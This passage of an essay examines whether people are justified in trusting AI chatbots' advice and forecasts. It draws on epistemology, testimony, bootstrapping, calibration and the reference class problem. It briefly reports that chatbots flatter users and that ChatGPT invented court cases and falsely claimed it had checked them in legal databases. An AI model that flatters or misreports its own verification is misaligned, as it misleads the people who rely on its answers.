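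Externalists also need to explain why it seems harsh to criticise Elena. Many would say she has an excuse but not a justification. The law of self-defence raises a similar dispute about people who respond to what only looks like an attack. Internalists reply with a more extreme case, in which someone has experiences exactly like yours but is wrong about nearly everything around her because a demon is deceiving her. They find it obvious that her beliefs are as justified as yours, and would say that Elena's are as justified as Maria's.

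| Position | Maria (90% version) | Elena (50% version) |
|---|---|---|
| Internalism, if their reasons are good enough | Justified | Justified |
| Internalism, if their reasons are too weak | Not justified | Not justified |
| Simple process reliabilism | Justified | Not justified, though perhaps excused |
| Process reliabilism with Goldman's extra condition | Justified, unless a reliable process available to her would have changed her mind | Not justified, though perhaps excused |

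### Whether a belief is justified and what to do about it

The debate often confuses what makes a belief justified with what a person should do to form justified beliefs. A mushroom is safe to eat if it contains no poison, but "eat the ones without poison" is useless advice for someone who can't tell which ones those are. Similarly, externalists may be right about what makes a belief justified, but "rely on reliable AI systems" doesn't help Maria or Elena, who can't tell which version they have.

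Some internalists reject externalism because they think facts about justification should be able to guide people. Externalists answer that people can't always follow even rules about their own minds. For example, people who try never to go to bed angry sometimes don't notice that they are angry. That is true, but a rule that is occasionally hard to apply can still be useful, whereas Maria can't use a rule that tells her to trust the better version until she learns more.

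Norman's case may be persuasive partly because it seems he should have checked his hunch before believing it. Someone can agree with this and still think his belief is justified. BonJour adds that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago. If Norman had to bet on either this belief or the one from his clairvoyance, BonJour thinks it would be rational to bet on the Attorney General's location, even though the clairvoyance is completely reliable. Norman has to choose without knowing that it is reliable.

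Because Maria is about to risk her job, even an externalist should advise her to look for evidence about the chatbot first, if she can do so before the offer lapses. The externalist should give Elena the same advice. If each woman tested her version of the chatbot on factories whose fate she already knew, Elena would have a good chance of discovering that hers was no more accurate than chance. The company can measure the success rates of both versions, so it has no excuse for judging them by appearances.

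### A speaker or an instrument?

People have always relied on sources they haven't examined, especially other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of learning that a flock of geese has landed in the park from someone who has just been there. Philosophers call such reports testimony, and they disagree about whether the hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker.

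Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, say that a listener needs reasons of her own to believe what a speaker tells her. She might have found the speaker reliable before, or have noticed that people are usually right about such things. Her reasons must ultimately come from something other than what people tell her, such as what she has seen and remembers. Anti-reductionists, who often look back to Thomas Reid, say she may believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it. They point out that children learn most of what they know from adults long before they can judge whether an adult is reliable. Reductionists worry that this view would make it acceptable to be gullible.

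If a chatbot counts as a speaker, an anti-reductionist would let both Maria and Elena believe it by default, unless they had a reason for doubt, such as knowing that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear. A reductionist would require both to have positive reasons before believing it. Sanford Goldberg's view would again distinguish between the two women. He argues that a hearer who has done nothing wrong can still end up with an unjustified belief because the speaker's own belief wasn't reliable enough.

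But chatbots may not count as speakers. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate. He presumes that current AI systems have no mental states and so no intentions, though he acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher P.D. Magnus says he thinks a chatbot can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere, because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. By contrast, when a student tells him that they are from Vermont, he takes for granted that they know where they are from and are being sincere.

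Knowledge and sincerity are a large part of what makes it sensible to believe strangers by default. If chatbots lack both, being entitled to trust people doesn't automatically entitle us to trust chatbots, however human their replies sound. Magnus's further claim that a chatbot has no model of anything except text seems too strong, since he himself discusses a language model trained on Othello games that had developed an internal representation of the board. But a system could represent the world quite well and still not be sincere, so his point about trust still holds.

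If a chatbot is an instrument, what matters is whether it works, not whether it is honest. BonJour accepts that an outsider who knew that Norman's clairvoyance was reliable could use him like a thermometer. Norman can't do this himself because he doesn't know that he is reliable. An engineer who has tested the version of the chatbot Maria uses is in the outsider's position, but Maria isn't. So treating the chatbot as an instrument makes it harder to say that she may trust it without reasons, unless one accepts simple reliabilism.

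Bell suggests treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers when doing so helps answer a particular question, while keeping track of the differences. Maria could ask how far she would trust an adviser who has read nearly everything, tends to agree with whoever is asking, and rarely finds out how the advice turned out. She would probably consider the advice but check it.

Magnus argues that the usual ways of checking a source work badly on chatbots. A person who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Another check is to ask about things one already knows. This works on people because an adviser's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where one's own does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then go badly wrong about a closely related thesis that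 only a handful of papers mention by name. His example dates from 2023, and newer systems may pass it. Still, if Maria finds that a chatbot knows the entry requirements for nursing courses, she has learned little about its judgement on whether to become a nurse.

### Checking a source against itself

Reid thought it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. Jonathan Vogel described a less obvious version of this mistake in 2000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains his example of Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows. The gauge is in fact very reliable, but she doesn't know that. She reasons as follows:

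1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. Because it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two beliefs together and concludes that the gauge is right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days, with other readings.
5. Since the gauge has been right every time, she concludes that it is reliable.

Each step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to imply that her conclusion is justified, even though she has never checked the tank. Vogel calls this reasoning bootstrapping and thinks any theory that allows it must be wrong.

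A little probability shows why the method is worthless as a test. Roxanne counts a reading as correct whenever the gauge gives it, so the gauge is bound to get full marks:

P(full marks | reliable) = P(full marks | unreliable) = 1.

If she was 60% confident in the gauge before she began, she should still be 60% confident at the end. Suppose instead that she checks ten readings with a dipstick and all ten are right. If a good gauge is right 95% of the time and a bad one 50%, the probability of this result is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6 with a good gauge and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 with a bad one. The result is then about 600 times more likely with a good gauge, so her confidence should rise from 60% to about 99.9%.

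People do something similar with chatbots. Magnus writes that two American lawyers were fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult. Anyone could have checked properly by looking up the cases.

Maria has no equivalent of a dipstick or a legal database for checking the chatbot's answer about her father. She can ask the chatbot whether it is sure that she may leave, and it may give her a thoughtful defence of its first answer. If she counts this as confirmation, she is doing what Roxanne did. She could also ask her priest or her sister, but she would be comparing one moral judgement with another. For the forecast, she can test the chatbot on factories that have already closed or survived.

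Many reliabilists respond by ruling out investigations that could never count against the conclusion. It isn't only their problem, however. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that knowledge comes too easily on any theory that rejects this principle:

A source can give someone knowledge only if they know that the source is reliable.

Even this doesn't stop bootstrapping, because Roxanne could still learn about her petrol and her gauge at the same time. To stop it, the rule would have to be that she must know the gauge is reliable before she can learn anything from it. But if the same rule applied to every source, nobody could know anything. To find out whether eyesight is reliable, people have to use their eyes or some other source, and they would first have to know that the other source is reliable. William Alston concluded that nobody can show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without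 relying on them at some point. He admitted that this is little comfort, since a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way.

These difficulties are a good reason not to demand prior evidence for every source, but they don't apply to chatbots in the same way. Maria needs her senses and memory to check anything, and she can use them to check a chatbot. She can therefore require evidence before trusting it without becoming a sceptic about everything else.

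Maria has less to check the chatbot against on moral questions. She could ask it about easy cases, such as whether she may read her sister's diary, and see whether she agrees with its answers. Unlike Roxanne's method, this test could produce evidence against the chatbot, but it assumes that Maria's own moral judgement is sound, which she can't prove independently either. She still has reason to start from her own judgement, because she would need it even to decide whether to defer to the chatbot.

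### When institutions have the reasons

Most people who take medicine for high blood pressure have never read a clinical trial, but their trust seems justified because regulators and doctors have looked at the evidence on their behalf. This suggests that a user may rely on an AI without having her own evidence that it is reliable, if some institution has good evidence about it and she is connected to that institution in the right way. This position falls between requiring every user to have such evidence and requiring nobody to have any.

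Hila defends a view of this kind, in which justification is spread across a community. People should understand the grounds for a claim where they can, and otherwise keep assessing whether their sources are reliable. They have a particular duty to do this in their own areas of competence. Hila fears that if people get used to accepting correct answers from language models, fewer of them will understand the grounds, and the community as a whole will lose knowledge. His remedies include guidelines for individual users, norms within institutions, and legal limits.

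Suppose an independent institute tested Maria's version on thousands of past closures and gave it a seal, which appears in the app. Elena's version is newer and untested, but the company left the seal in place. On the institutional view, Maria's belief is justified and Elena's isn't, because nobody has evidence that Elena's version works. This verdict is externalist, since the two women see identical screens. An internalist could count the seal as equally good evidence for both. But everyone can agree that a seal should name the version tested, so that users can check whether they have it.

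Maria also needs some reason to trust the institute, because without one its seal gives her no reason to trust the chatbot. An institute is often easier to assess than a chatbot, since she can find out who pays for it, whether it publishes its methods, and whether it has ever failed a product. If the company had tested the model by asking the same model to mark its own answers, the seal would rest on Roxanne's reasoning, applied on a larger scale.

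An institution can have the reasons on Maria's behalf only if someone can get them. Records of past closures could provide reasons to rely on the forecast, and follow-ups of workers who retrained could provide some reasons to rely on the advice. For the moral judgement, the institute could ask a panel of ethicists to mark the replies, but a high score would show only that the panel agreed with the replies.

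Maria therefore has to look at the reasons in the reply to her question about her father. If those reasons are that her sister lives next door and that her father has urged her to go, she can check whether they are true and decide how much they matter. To that extent she is relying on her own judgement, and the chatbot's success rate matters less, though it still matters because the reply may leave out a consideration that would have changed her mind.

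## What does it mean for a forecaster to be well calibrated?

Since a single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right figure for Maria's plant, statisticians judge probabilities in bulk. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events it rates at 70% happen, about 30% of the events it rates at 30% happen, and so on. If n(p) is the number of events it rates at p, and h(p) is how many of these happen, it is perfectly calibrated when

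h(p) ÷ n(p) = p

for every p it uses. A calibration curve plots the observed frequency against the stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a straight diagonal line. If only 75% of the events rated at 90% happen, the curve falls below the line at that point, and the forecaster is overconfident there.

A forecaster can pass this test while ignoring useful information. Suppose an AI system gives each of 200 plants a 70% chance of closing, and 140 close. The forecasts match the overall closure rate, but it could be that 85 of the 100 plants with falling orders closed and only 55 of the 100 with steady orders did. If the system knew about the orders, it should have given the two groups different forecasts. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) sets out a series of increasingly strict definitions to address this problem. The weakest requires only that the average forecast match the overall frequency,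 while the strictest requires a match within every group that someone could have identified from the forecaster's information.

Dawid also explains why it is fair to demand calibration. Mathematically, anyone who believes their own probabilities must be certain that those probabilities will turn out to be calibrated in the long run. Poor long-run calibration therefore shows that something was wrong with the probabilities, but good calibration proves much less about whether they were right.

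### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared distance between the forecasts and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where N is the number of forecasts and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the plant closes and 0.49 if it stays open.

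The score rewards honesty. If a forecaster thinks the chance is q but announces p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

which is lowest when p = q. Exaggerating for effect makes the expected score worse.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Murphy called it "reliability", which is confusing because a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate, the share of all events that happened. It is high when a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty, which no forecaster can change, is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate.

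Suppose 50 out of 100 plants close. Ada gives every plant a 50% chance of closing. Ben gives half of the plants a 70% chance, and 35 of them close. He gives the other half a 30% chance, and 15 of them close. Cleo divides the plants into the same two groups but gives them chances of 90% and 10%.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
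| Ben | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Cleo | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For example, Ben's score is (70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) ÷ 100 = 0.21, because 70 of his forecasts were on the right side of 50% and 30 were on the wrong side.

Ada and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben's forecasts contain any information about a particular plant. Ada's would still be useful to a government that has to budget for redundancy payments, since they add up to the right number of closures. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) makes the general point that people can learn from calibrated forecasts how many events to expect, but not which ones. That is enough if each event matters equally to them. Maria cares about one plant much more than the others, so Ada's forecasts don't help her.

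Cleo scores no better than Ada, although she knows as much as Ben. Her problem is easy to fix. Anyone who has seen her record can read her 90% as 70% and her 10% as 30%. People who build forecasting bots do something similar with a method called Platt scaling, which converts each stated probability p into a new one, p′, by the formula

ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

They choose a and b to fit past results. With a = 0 and b ≈ 0.39, the formula turns Cleo's forecasts into Ben's. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that this kind of correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The bots' original forecasts must have been somewhat miscalibrated, though the gain alone doesn't show whether they were too far from 50% or too close to it. This kind of formula couldn't help Ada, because she gives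 every plant the same figure.

### How many forecasts it takes

Real records are never as neat as Ben's, because chance moves the frequencies around. If each of 100 events really has a 70% chance and they are independent of each other, the standard error of the observed frequency is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046,

or 4.6 percentage points. The frequency will land between about 61% and 79% in roughly 95 cases out of 100. So if 63 of the 100 plants close, that is weak evidence of overconfidence, and if exactly 70 close, the forecaster may still be several points off. Getting the standard error down to one point takes 2,100 forecasts, all of them at 70%.

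Dawid's stricter tests need even more data, because they divide the record into smaller groups. With 25 forecasts in a group, the standard error is about 9 points. Plant closures also aren't independent. If a recession closes dozens of plants at once, a record of 100 plants may contain little more information than a record of a few recessions.

### Calibration without knowledge

Ada knew nothing about individual plants, but she knew that half of them would close. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even that much.

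Foster and Vohra's result is easiest to understand as a game. In each round the forecaster announces a probability, and an opponent who knows the forecaster's method decides whether the event happens. If the method is a fixed rule, the opponent can make the forecasts badly calibrated by causing the event whenever the forecast is below 50% and preventing it otherwise. Foster and Vohra let the forecaster choose the probability partly at random, so the opponent knows how likely each forecast is but must decide before seeing which one is chosen. They proved that some methods of this kind become calibrated in the long run whatever the opponent does.

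A simpler version, which Foster published in 1999, works roughly like this:

1. The forecaster uses only round figures, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
2. For each figure, the forecaster keeps a tally of how many more or fewer events have happened than the figure implied.
3. If the tally for some figure is zero, the forecaster announces that figure.
4. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring figures of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. The forecaster chooses between these two at random.

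Suppose that six more plants than expected have closed after forecasts of 30%, and three fewer than expected after forecasts of 40%. The forecaster then says 30% with probability 1/3 and 40% with probability 2/3. If the next plant closes, the record improves if the forecast was 40% and worsens if it was 30%. If the plant survives, the opposite happens. These probabilities make the expected effect on the overall record about the same either way, so neither outcome gives the opponent an advantage. The remaining error is about the size of the gap between neighbouring figures, so a finer scale reduces it.

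This forecaster has never looked at a plant's orders, owners or wages, so a long, well-calibrated record does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about its subject. Stricter tests help somewhat. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a randomized method can also stay calibrated on many chosen parts of the record, such as every second day. But if it rains every second day, a method that passes this test has to learn enough about the weather to give high probabilities of rain on the wet days and low ones on the dry days.

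There is no reason to think chatbots work like Foster and Vohra's forecaster. Their method also requires continual feedback on how past forecasts turned out, which would be very slow for forecasts about the next two years. The practical lesson is to look at resolution as well as calibration, or at least to check whether a forecaster's Brier score is better than the score for always stating the base rate.

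### How AI forecasters compare with people in 2026

The best-known test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported that superforecasters still outperformed every model. Their Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

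By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, and the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

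The comparison is also indirect. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous writer, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single occasion in July 2024, and that the AI systems have been answering other questions since. The difficulty adjustment is meant to correct for this. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the superforecasters had to answer many questions under severe time pressure. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable.

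How ForecastBench chooses its questions matters even more for Maria. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and computers generate the other half from databases of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. For the market questions, entrants on the main leaderboard can see the market's own probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus asked how well someone would do by simply copying it. The leaderboard uses an index,

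100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score),

on which always saying 50% earns about 50 points. On 11 August 2026, Cassi's system had 76.6 points on market questions, the superforecasters had 75.6, and copying would have earned 70.9. Of the 527 entries Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have passed a test run on them alone.

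ForecastBench also gives its own test models the same questions with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, and the lower score is barely better than always saying 50%. Nobody runs a betting market on Maria's plant, so the lower score may be closer to her situation, but it probably understates what a current chatbot can do because these test models couldn't search the news.

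Metaculus, whose question writers compose questions by hand, compared a team of its best human forecasters with a team of the best bots in four consecutive quarters up to mid-2025. The humans did better every time, although in one quarter the lead was small enough to be chance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that they were still ahead of individual bots as of May 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Out of hundreds of entrants, AIs also took second and fifth place, and humans took third and fourth.

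Metaculus ranks entrants by how they do relative to each other, so these results can't be read as Brier scores. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournament results to exhibition matches. Entrants don't all answer the same number of questions, and luck can strongly affect the results of a single season. Still, the AI systems have now done well on two differently designed tests, and both results would be hard to explain by luck or by copying prices.

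Most of this evidence concerns the near future. ForecastBench publishes a preliminary ranking about ten days after a system's first forecasts and a fuller one after 50 days. The Cup's questions had to resolve by September. Of the 90 market questions the superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later, so the scores are least informative about the slowest questions. A system that is excellent at predicting next month's share prices may be much worse at predicting which factories will close within two years.

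### The figures that chatbots give

Most of the top systems in these rankings are specialized ones that run many searches and combine several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) describes a test closer to typing a question into a chatbot. Six models were given 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no market price, and asked for a probability for each.

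On the later half of the questions, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models knew something, but not much. For Claude Opus the score splits as follows:

0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

The square root of the calibration error suggests that the stated probabilities were typically about 11 points from the observed frequencies. Opus was a little worse than Ben in both calibration and resolution. These weren't the newest models, and some may have had an unfair advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, after some of the questions had resolved, so it could have included the answers. But Opus 4.1 had the best score, and its training data probably ended before any of the later questions resolved.

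Li and colleagues cite a less favourable 2025 study by Lukas Nel, in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from another prediction market, Kalshi, and mostly did worse than predicting the base rate would have. So users can't assume that a chatbot's percentages are calibrated, because calibration seems to depend on the model and the questions.

Probabilities are harder to check when they are given in words. If Maria's chatbot had written that the plant "may well close", we would have to decide what frequency the phrase stands for before we could test whether such statements are calibrated. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change solved this by publishing a scale, which Dawid quotes: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Maria can ask her chatbot for a number, but if it uses "likely" for everything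 from 55% to 95%, the number may be a guess at what the word meant.

Even a number may be less trustworthy in Maria's case than in the tests, because Li and colleagues gave the models only a neutral question, while Maria had also told her chatbot about her worries and her wish to become a nurse.

Her decision also depends on conditional forecasts, such as how likely she is to find a nursing job if she retrains. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Astral Codex Ten's article. The experts quoted in the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

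## What does a good record say about one forecast that has not resolved?

Suppose the AI system behind Maria's forecast has an excellent record. It has given 1,000 past events a 70% chance, and about 700 of them happened. This record shows that anyone who picked one of those events at random would have had about a 70% chance of picking one that happened. It doesn't quite show that Maria's plant has a 70% chance of closing, because she knows which plant she is asking about, what it makes and how its orders are going. Any of these facts may put the closure in a group of events where far more or far fewer than 70% happened.

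### One plant in many groups

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* in 1876. He considered the chance that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to the group of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the group of people with consumption, and the two groups have very different survival rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class. A reference class is the group to which someone assigns a single case in order to give it a probability. The problem is closely related to the generality problem, which concerns types of process instead of types of case.

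Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That often fails to pick out a single class, because two classes can overlap without either containing the other. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert, 2024) describes the American case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at an airport with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. To sentence him, the court had to estimate how much he had smuggled on perhaps eight trips in total. A government statistician used data on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over roughly the same period. But Shonubi also belonged to the class of toll booth operators, who as a group presumably smuggle almost no heroin.

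Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of this problem arise in the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. These include subjectivism, on which a probability is a person's degree of confidence. A subjectivist can say that Maria's probability is however confident she happens to be. But if Maria wants a reason to be 70% confident instead of 40%, she has to decide which facts about the plant to rely on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that treating probabilities as degrees of confidence leaves open the hard question of what objective considerations should constrain them.

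### Three calibrated forecasters who disagree

A made-up example shows how much the choice of class can matter. Suppose we divide 1,000 plants into four groups, or cells, of 250 each, by whether orders are falling or steady and whether the machines are old or new. Ada knows neither fact about any plant and always says 50%. Dan sees only the orders, and Fay sees only the machines.

| Plants | Share that close | Ada | Dan | Fay |
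|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling orders, old machines | 90% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Falling orders, new machines | 70% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Steady orders, old machines | 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Steady orders, new machines | 10% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

All three forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Dan gives 500 plants an 80% chance of closing, and 400 of them (225 + 175) close. Fay gives 500 plants a 40% chance, and 200 of them (175 + 25) close. Yet if Maria's plant has falling orders and new machines, Dan gives it an 80% chance of closing, Fay gives it 40%, and the other forecaster gives it 50%.

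Someone who knew both Dan's and Fay's records, and that the four cells were the same size, could work out only that between 60% and 80% of the plants in Maria's cell close. To find that the figure is 70%, they would need data on the cell itself.

The Brier scores are 0.25 for Ada, 0.16 for Dan and 0.24 for Fay, so Maria has good reason to prefer Dan. His forecast is also the closest to the true share in every cell. But that depends on how finely the plants are divided. Suppose half the plants in Maria's cell have an owner with another factory nearby, and 92% of those plants close, compared with 48% of the other half. If Maria's plant is in the other half, Ada's 50% is much closer to the true share than Dan's 80%, although Ada knows nothing and Dan has the better record.

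In a similar example from medicine, Chang and colleagues cite a 2012 study of three validated scores for heart disease risk. The scores use similar risk factors but come from different sets of patients. Doctors recommend aspirin to people at high risk but not to people at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used.

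In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) develops the point in a debate about fairness. Many writers in that debate hold that if a risk score is calibrated for both black and white people, the same score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu objects that each person also belongs to other groups. In her example, Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of 20-year-old white women. Calibration by race and by age doesn't determine which of these figures applies to Emily.

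Hu's argument also applies to forecasts of plant closures, though she doesn't discuss them. An AI system might be calibrated on questions about factories and on questions from worried workers, but not on worried workers' questions about factories. Hu adds that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because one can always group together the cases that an imperfect predictor got wrong. Requiring calibration within every group is too strict for forecasting. Dan would fail because of the 100 plants that he rated at 80% and that stayed open, but nobody could have identified that group beforehand. Dawid's strictest definition of calibration is fairer because it covers only groups that Dan could have recognised from his own information.

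### Does Maria's plant have a probability of its own?

The probability of an event that can happen only once, such as the closure of Maria's plant, is called an individual probability. Nobody can measure one directly. Of the 250 plants in her cell, 175 closed. Each plant may have had a 70% chance of closing, or 175 may have been bound to close from the start and the other 75 bound to survive. The list of closures would look the same either way. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, make this point about rain and doubt that aiming for the true individual probabilities is meaningful.

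Dawid surveys two ways of connecting individual probabilities with frequencies, one of which starts with groups. Suppose a student, Karl, is about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he has failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both seem reasonable, and they will usually differ. Adding more facts about Karl doesn't clearly help, because the group of students who match him shrinks until only Karl is left.

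The other way starts with forecasts for individuals and tests them against groups. Suppose two forecasters have the same information and both meet the strictest definition of calibration. Dawid shows that their forecasts must then converge as the sequence of cases goes on. This result is surprisingly strong because nobody had to choose a reference class. But it holds only in the limit, so either forecaster could change the figures for any finite number of plants, including Maria's, and still pass the calibration test. No method is guaranteed to pass whatever happens. The forecasts also depend on the information, so two forecasters who also knew about the owner's other factories would converge on different figures from the first pair.

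Chang and colleagues quote this result as showing that the reference class problem can be solved. Dawid himself is more cautious. He thinks there are no objective individual risks for a forecaster to estimate, and that a forecaster whose forecasts have passed suitable tests has earned "some limited confidence" in a single forecast. He also points out that using more detailed information could make a forecast fit the case more closely, but makes it harder to produce valid forecasts. It can therefore be sensible to use only a few simple facts about each case.

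### Checking many groups at once

Computer scientists have looked for tests that work with a finite amount of data. The best known is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. The tester lists groups, which may overlap, and the forecaster has to be calibrated within each one. In the example, the list might contain plants with falling orders, steady orders, old machines and new machines. Dan would fail this test because, among plants with new machines, 70% of those he gave an 80% chance of closing do close, as do 10% of those he gave a 20% chance.

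Roth and colleagues explain that multicalibration needs only modestly more data as the number of listed groups grows. But the guarantee covers only those groups, and two forecasters who give different probabilities can both meet it. Someone who says 70% for every plant in Maria's cell passes the test. So does someone who says 92% when the owner has another factory nearby and 48% when it doesn't, because that person is also calibrated in every listed group.

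Dwork and colleagues proposed a related idea, outcome indistinguishability, in 2021. A computer uses the forecaster's probabilities to simulate whether each plant closes, so a plant rated at 70% closes in about 70% of the runs. The forecaster passes if a chosen set of tests can't distinguish the simulated outcomes from the real ones. In stricter versions, the tests can also use the forecasts themselves, or even the workings of the forecasting program. Passing shows only that these tests found no difference, not that the probabilities are the true ones or that true probabilities exist.

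Hu thinks multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it comes closer to solving the reference class problem. She adds that someone who had solved the problem wouldn't need calibration, since they could look up the frequency in the right class. That is true, but Maria has neither the solution nor the data. A test that rules out large errors in a few hundred groups is still useful to her, even if it misses some errors.

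### How two forecasters can correct each other

Roth and colleagues take a different approach. They use the disagreement between two forecasters to find the group on which at least one of them is wrong. With Dan and Fay, and with the details of rounding left out, it works like this:

1. They agree on a tolerance, say 15 percentage points, and list the plants on which they differ by more than that. Here they differ by at least 20 points on all 1,000.
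2. They split the list in two. Dan's figure is higher for the 500 plants with falling orders, and Fay's is higher for the 500 with steady orders.
3. They compare their average forecasts in each half with the share of plants that closed. For falling orders, Dan's average is 80% and Fay's is 50%, and 80% closed. Fay's forecasts for this half are therefore too low.
4. Fay adds the missing 30 points to each of these forecasts, so her 60% becomes 90% and her 40% becomes 70%.
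5. They repeat the procedure until they differ by more than the tolerance on only a small share of plants. For steady orders, Fay's average is 50% but only 20% closed, so she subtracts 30 points.

Fay's forecasts now match the frequencies in all four cells, although she has never seen an order book. She got the information from Dan's forecasts. Each correction lowers the Brier score by

share of plants corrected × (average error)² = 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045,

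so two corrections take her from 0.24 to 0.15. Dan still says 80% and 20%, but he is now within 10 points of her everywhere, and they stop.

Real cases won't work out so neatly, but Roth and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends after a limited number of corrections. The two forecasters then agree, within the tolerance, on all but a small share of cases, and each correction has made one of them more accurate. The proof doesn't guarantee that either forecaster is right. If Ada and Fay had compared their original forecasts, they would have differed by only 10 points on every plant, so the procedure would have stopped without correcting anything, leaving them at 50% and 40% for a plant in the 70% cell.

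The forecasters also need fresh cases with known outcomes, which neither of them used to build their forecasts. If α is the share of cases on which they may still disagree and ε is the tolerance, the number required grows roughly as

1 ÷ (α³ × ε²).

With both set at 10%, this comes to 100,000 cases, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Roth and colleagues call the requirement remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the forecasters' models are. It might be small for hospital patients or rainy days, but few countries will have 100,000 well-documented factories whose outcomes are known. The formula covers the worst case, though, so fewer cases may be enough in practice.

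Even then, Maria's plant could be among the few on which the forecasters still disagree. Roth and colleagues illustrate this objection with a man called Kasey, who has no reason to care that two models agree about 99% of other people. They answer that when such cases are rare, a decision-maker can give them more attention, for instance by sending them to a panel of experts. This seems right as a policy for a hospital. Maria has no such panel, but a disagreement between two well-tested systems is still a sign that she should look into her plant more closely.

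A later paper, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, sensibly argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

### Is it a real problem?

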